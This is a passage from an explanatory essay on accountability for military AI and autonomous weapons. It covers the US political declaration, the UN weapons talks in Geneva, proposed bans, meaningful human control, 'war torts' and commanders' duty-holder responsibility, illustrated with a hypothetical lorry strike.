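The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They agree that military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". They also agree that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and that personnel should have enough training to understand what a system can and cannot do. States should test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

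If an army followed this advice, the analyst in the lorry example would know what a score of 87% meant, and someone would have tested the software on water lorries. But the declaration is not legally binding, no body checks compliance, and Russia and China have not endorsed it. A victim could cite it to show what careful states consider good practice, but could not use it to claim a right.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

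States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. American and Russian diplomats have long argued that existing law is adequate. China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous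 lethal weapons, but its definition, which requires that a weapon be impossible to switch off, for instance, is so narrow that few real weapons would qualify.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states will "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group can develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down.

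The states have moved from discussing the subject to drafting text, but the countries with the most to lose from a treaty can still block it in 2028. Supporters could instead turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The ICRC notes that in October, 163 states in an Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations.

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. One of its officials told Al-Monitor (2026) that bans were essential for weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict and for weapons that directly target people. In August the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, as opposed to civilian objects that an army is using. In its position paper, it notes that armies already use most autonomous weapons this way, against missiles, radars or warships, with few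 civilians nearby and an operator who can intervene. Human Rights Watch, a founder of Stop Killer Robots, also wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that work without meaningful human control.

### A ban

Banning an autonomous weapon would prevent a responsibility gap by keeping the weapon out of use. A ban makes most sense for weapons that target people, because a person, unlike a tank, can stop being a lawful target in seconds. For example, nobody may attack a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

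Enforcement is the main difficulty with a ban on autonomous weapons. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs approval for each attack may become autonomous after a software update. The states most likely to use such weapons may also refuse to join, as happened with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated without requiring consensus. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five countries bordering Russia left after it invaded Ukraine. Still, more than 150 states remain in the treaty, so a ban without the great powers can protect many people. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected people on a list like the one attributed to Lavender, because humans approved those attacks.

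### Meaningful human control

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It has attracted wide support partly because states can read it differently, and the United States prefers "judgment" because a human hand on the controls does not always make an attack more accurate. The idea is useful only if it leads to requirements that somebody can check. For the lorry strike, these might be:

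- The analyst has a minimum time for each target and can see the evidence behind the score.
- The munition searches a smaller area and attacks only the vehicle the commander approved.
- If the operator loses the link, the munition abandons the attack.
- The system records what each person saw, so that investigators can question them about it.

The third rule would have saved the four people in the lorry. It would also let an enemy defeat the munition by jamming it, and armies at war want autonomy because it resists jamming. A commander might accept this weakness near a town but not on the open sea, where there are few civilians to protect. Requirements that vary with the setting are harder to write into a treaty than a ban, but they give commanders duties they can be held responsible for neglecting. They would also apply to software that only suggests targets, if governments wrote them for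 the whole sequence.

### War torts

In a 2016 article, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual was at fault. In 2022 she extended the idea to harm that civilians suffer from lawful acts of war, whether or not autonomous weapons were involved.

States are already responsible under international law for violations by their armed forces, but they have no duty to pay for lawful mistakes, and victims usually have no court in which to sue. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Commanders had watched a man's car for hours and mistaken him for a bomber. A US Air Force review found mistakes but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. It offered the family condolence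 payments, which it treats as voluntary. Under Crootof's later proposal, the family could bring a claim without proving a violation.

This would also suit the lorry strike, because the relatives would need to show only that the munition killed the four people. Regular payments would give the army a reason to fix its software and create a record of failures that later commanders could not ignore. Critics worry that rich states would treat the payments as the price of killing civilians. That is a reason to keep criminal law alongside war torts, as Crootof intends, because compensation does not replace blame. A greater problem is that the states that would pay the most would have to agree to the scheme. A government could start smaller by making its own payments compulsory.

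### A commander's advance acceptance

A commander could also accept responsibility before a weapon is launched, as Champagne and Tonkens suggest, and so undertake to explain a bad strike and show what she had checked. The British armed forces have a similar system for aviation safety. After a Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an independent review criticised an arrangement in which nobody was clearly responsible for the risk. Named officers, called "duty holders", are now personally accountable for keeping the risk to life from their aircraft tolerable, and they can ground those aircraft.

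The power to ground the munition removes much of the worry that a volunteer would only be there to take the blame. A duty holder for the munition would have received the reports of the first two water lorries and could have grounded it before the third. However, aviation duty holders mainly protect their own crews and the public at home, whose families can complain to a member of parliament. The relatives of the people in the lorry are on the other side of a war, so an army that appointed such an officer would also need to give them a way to question that officer.
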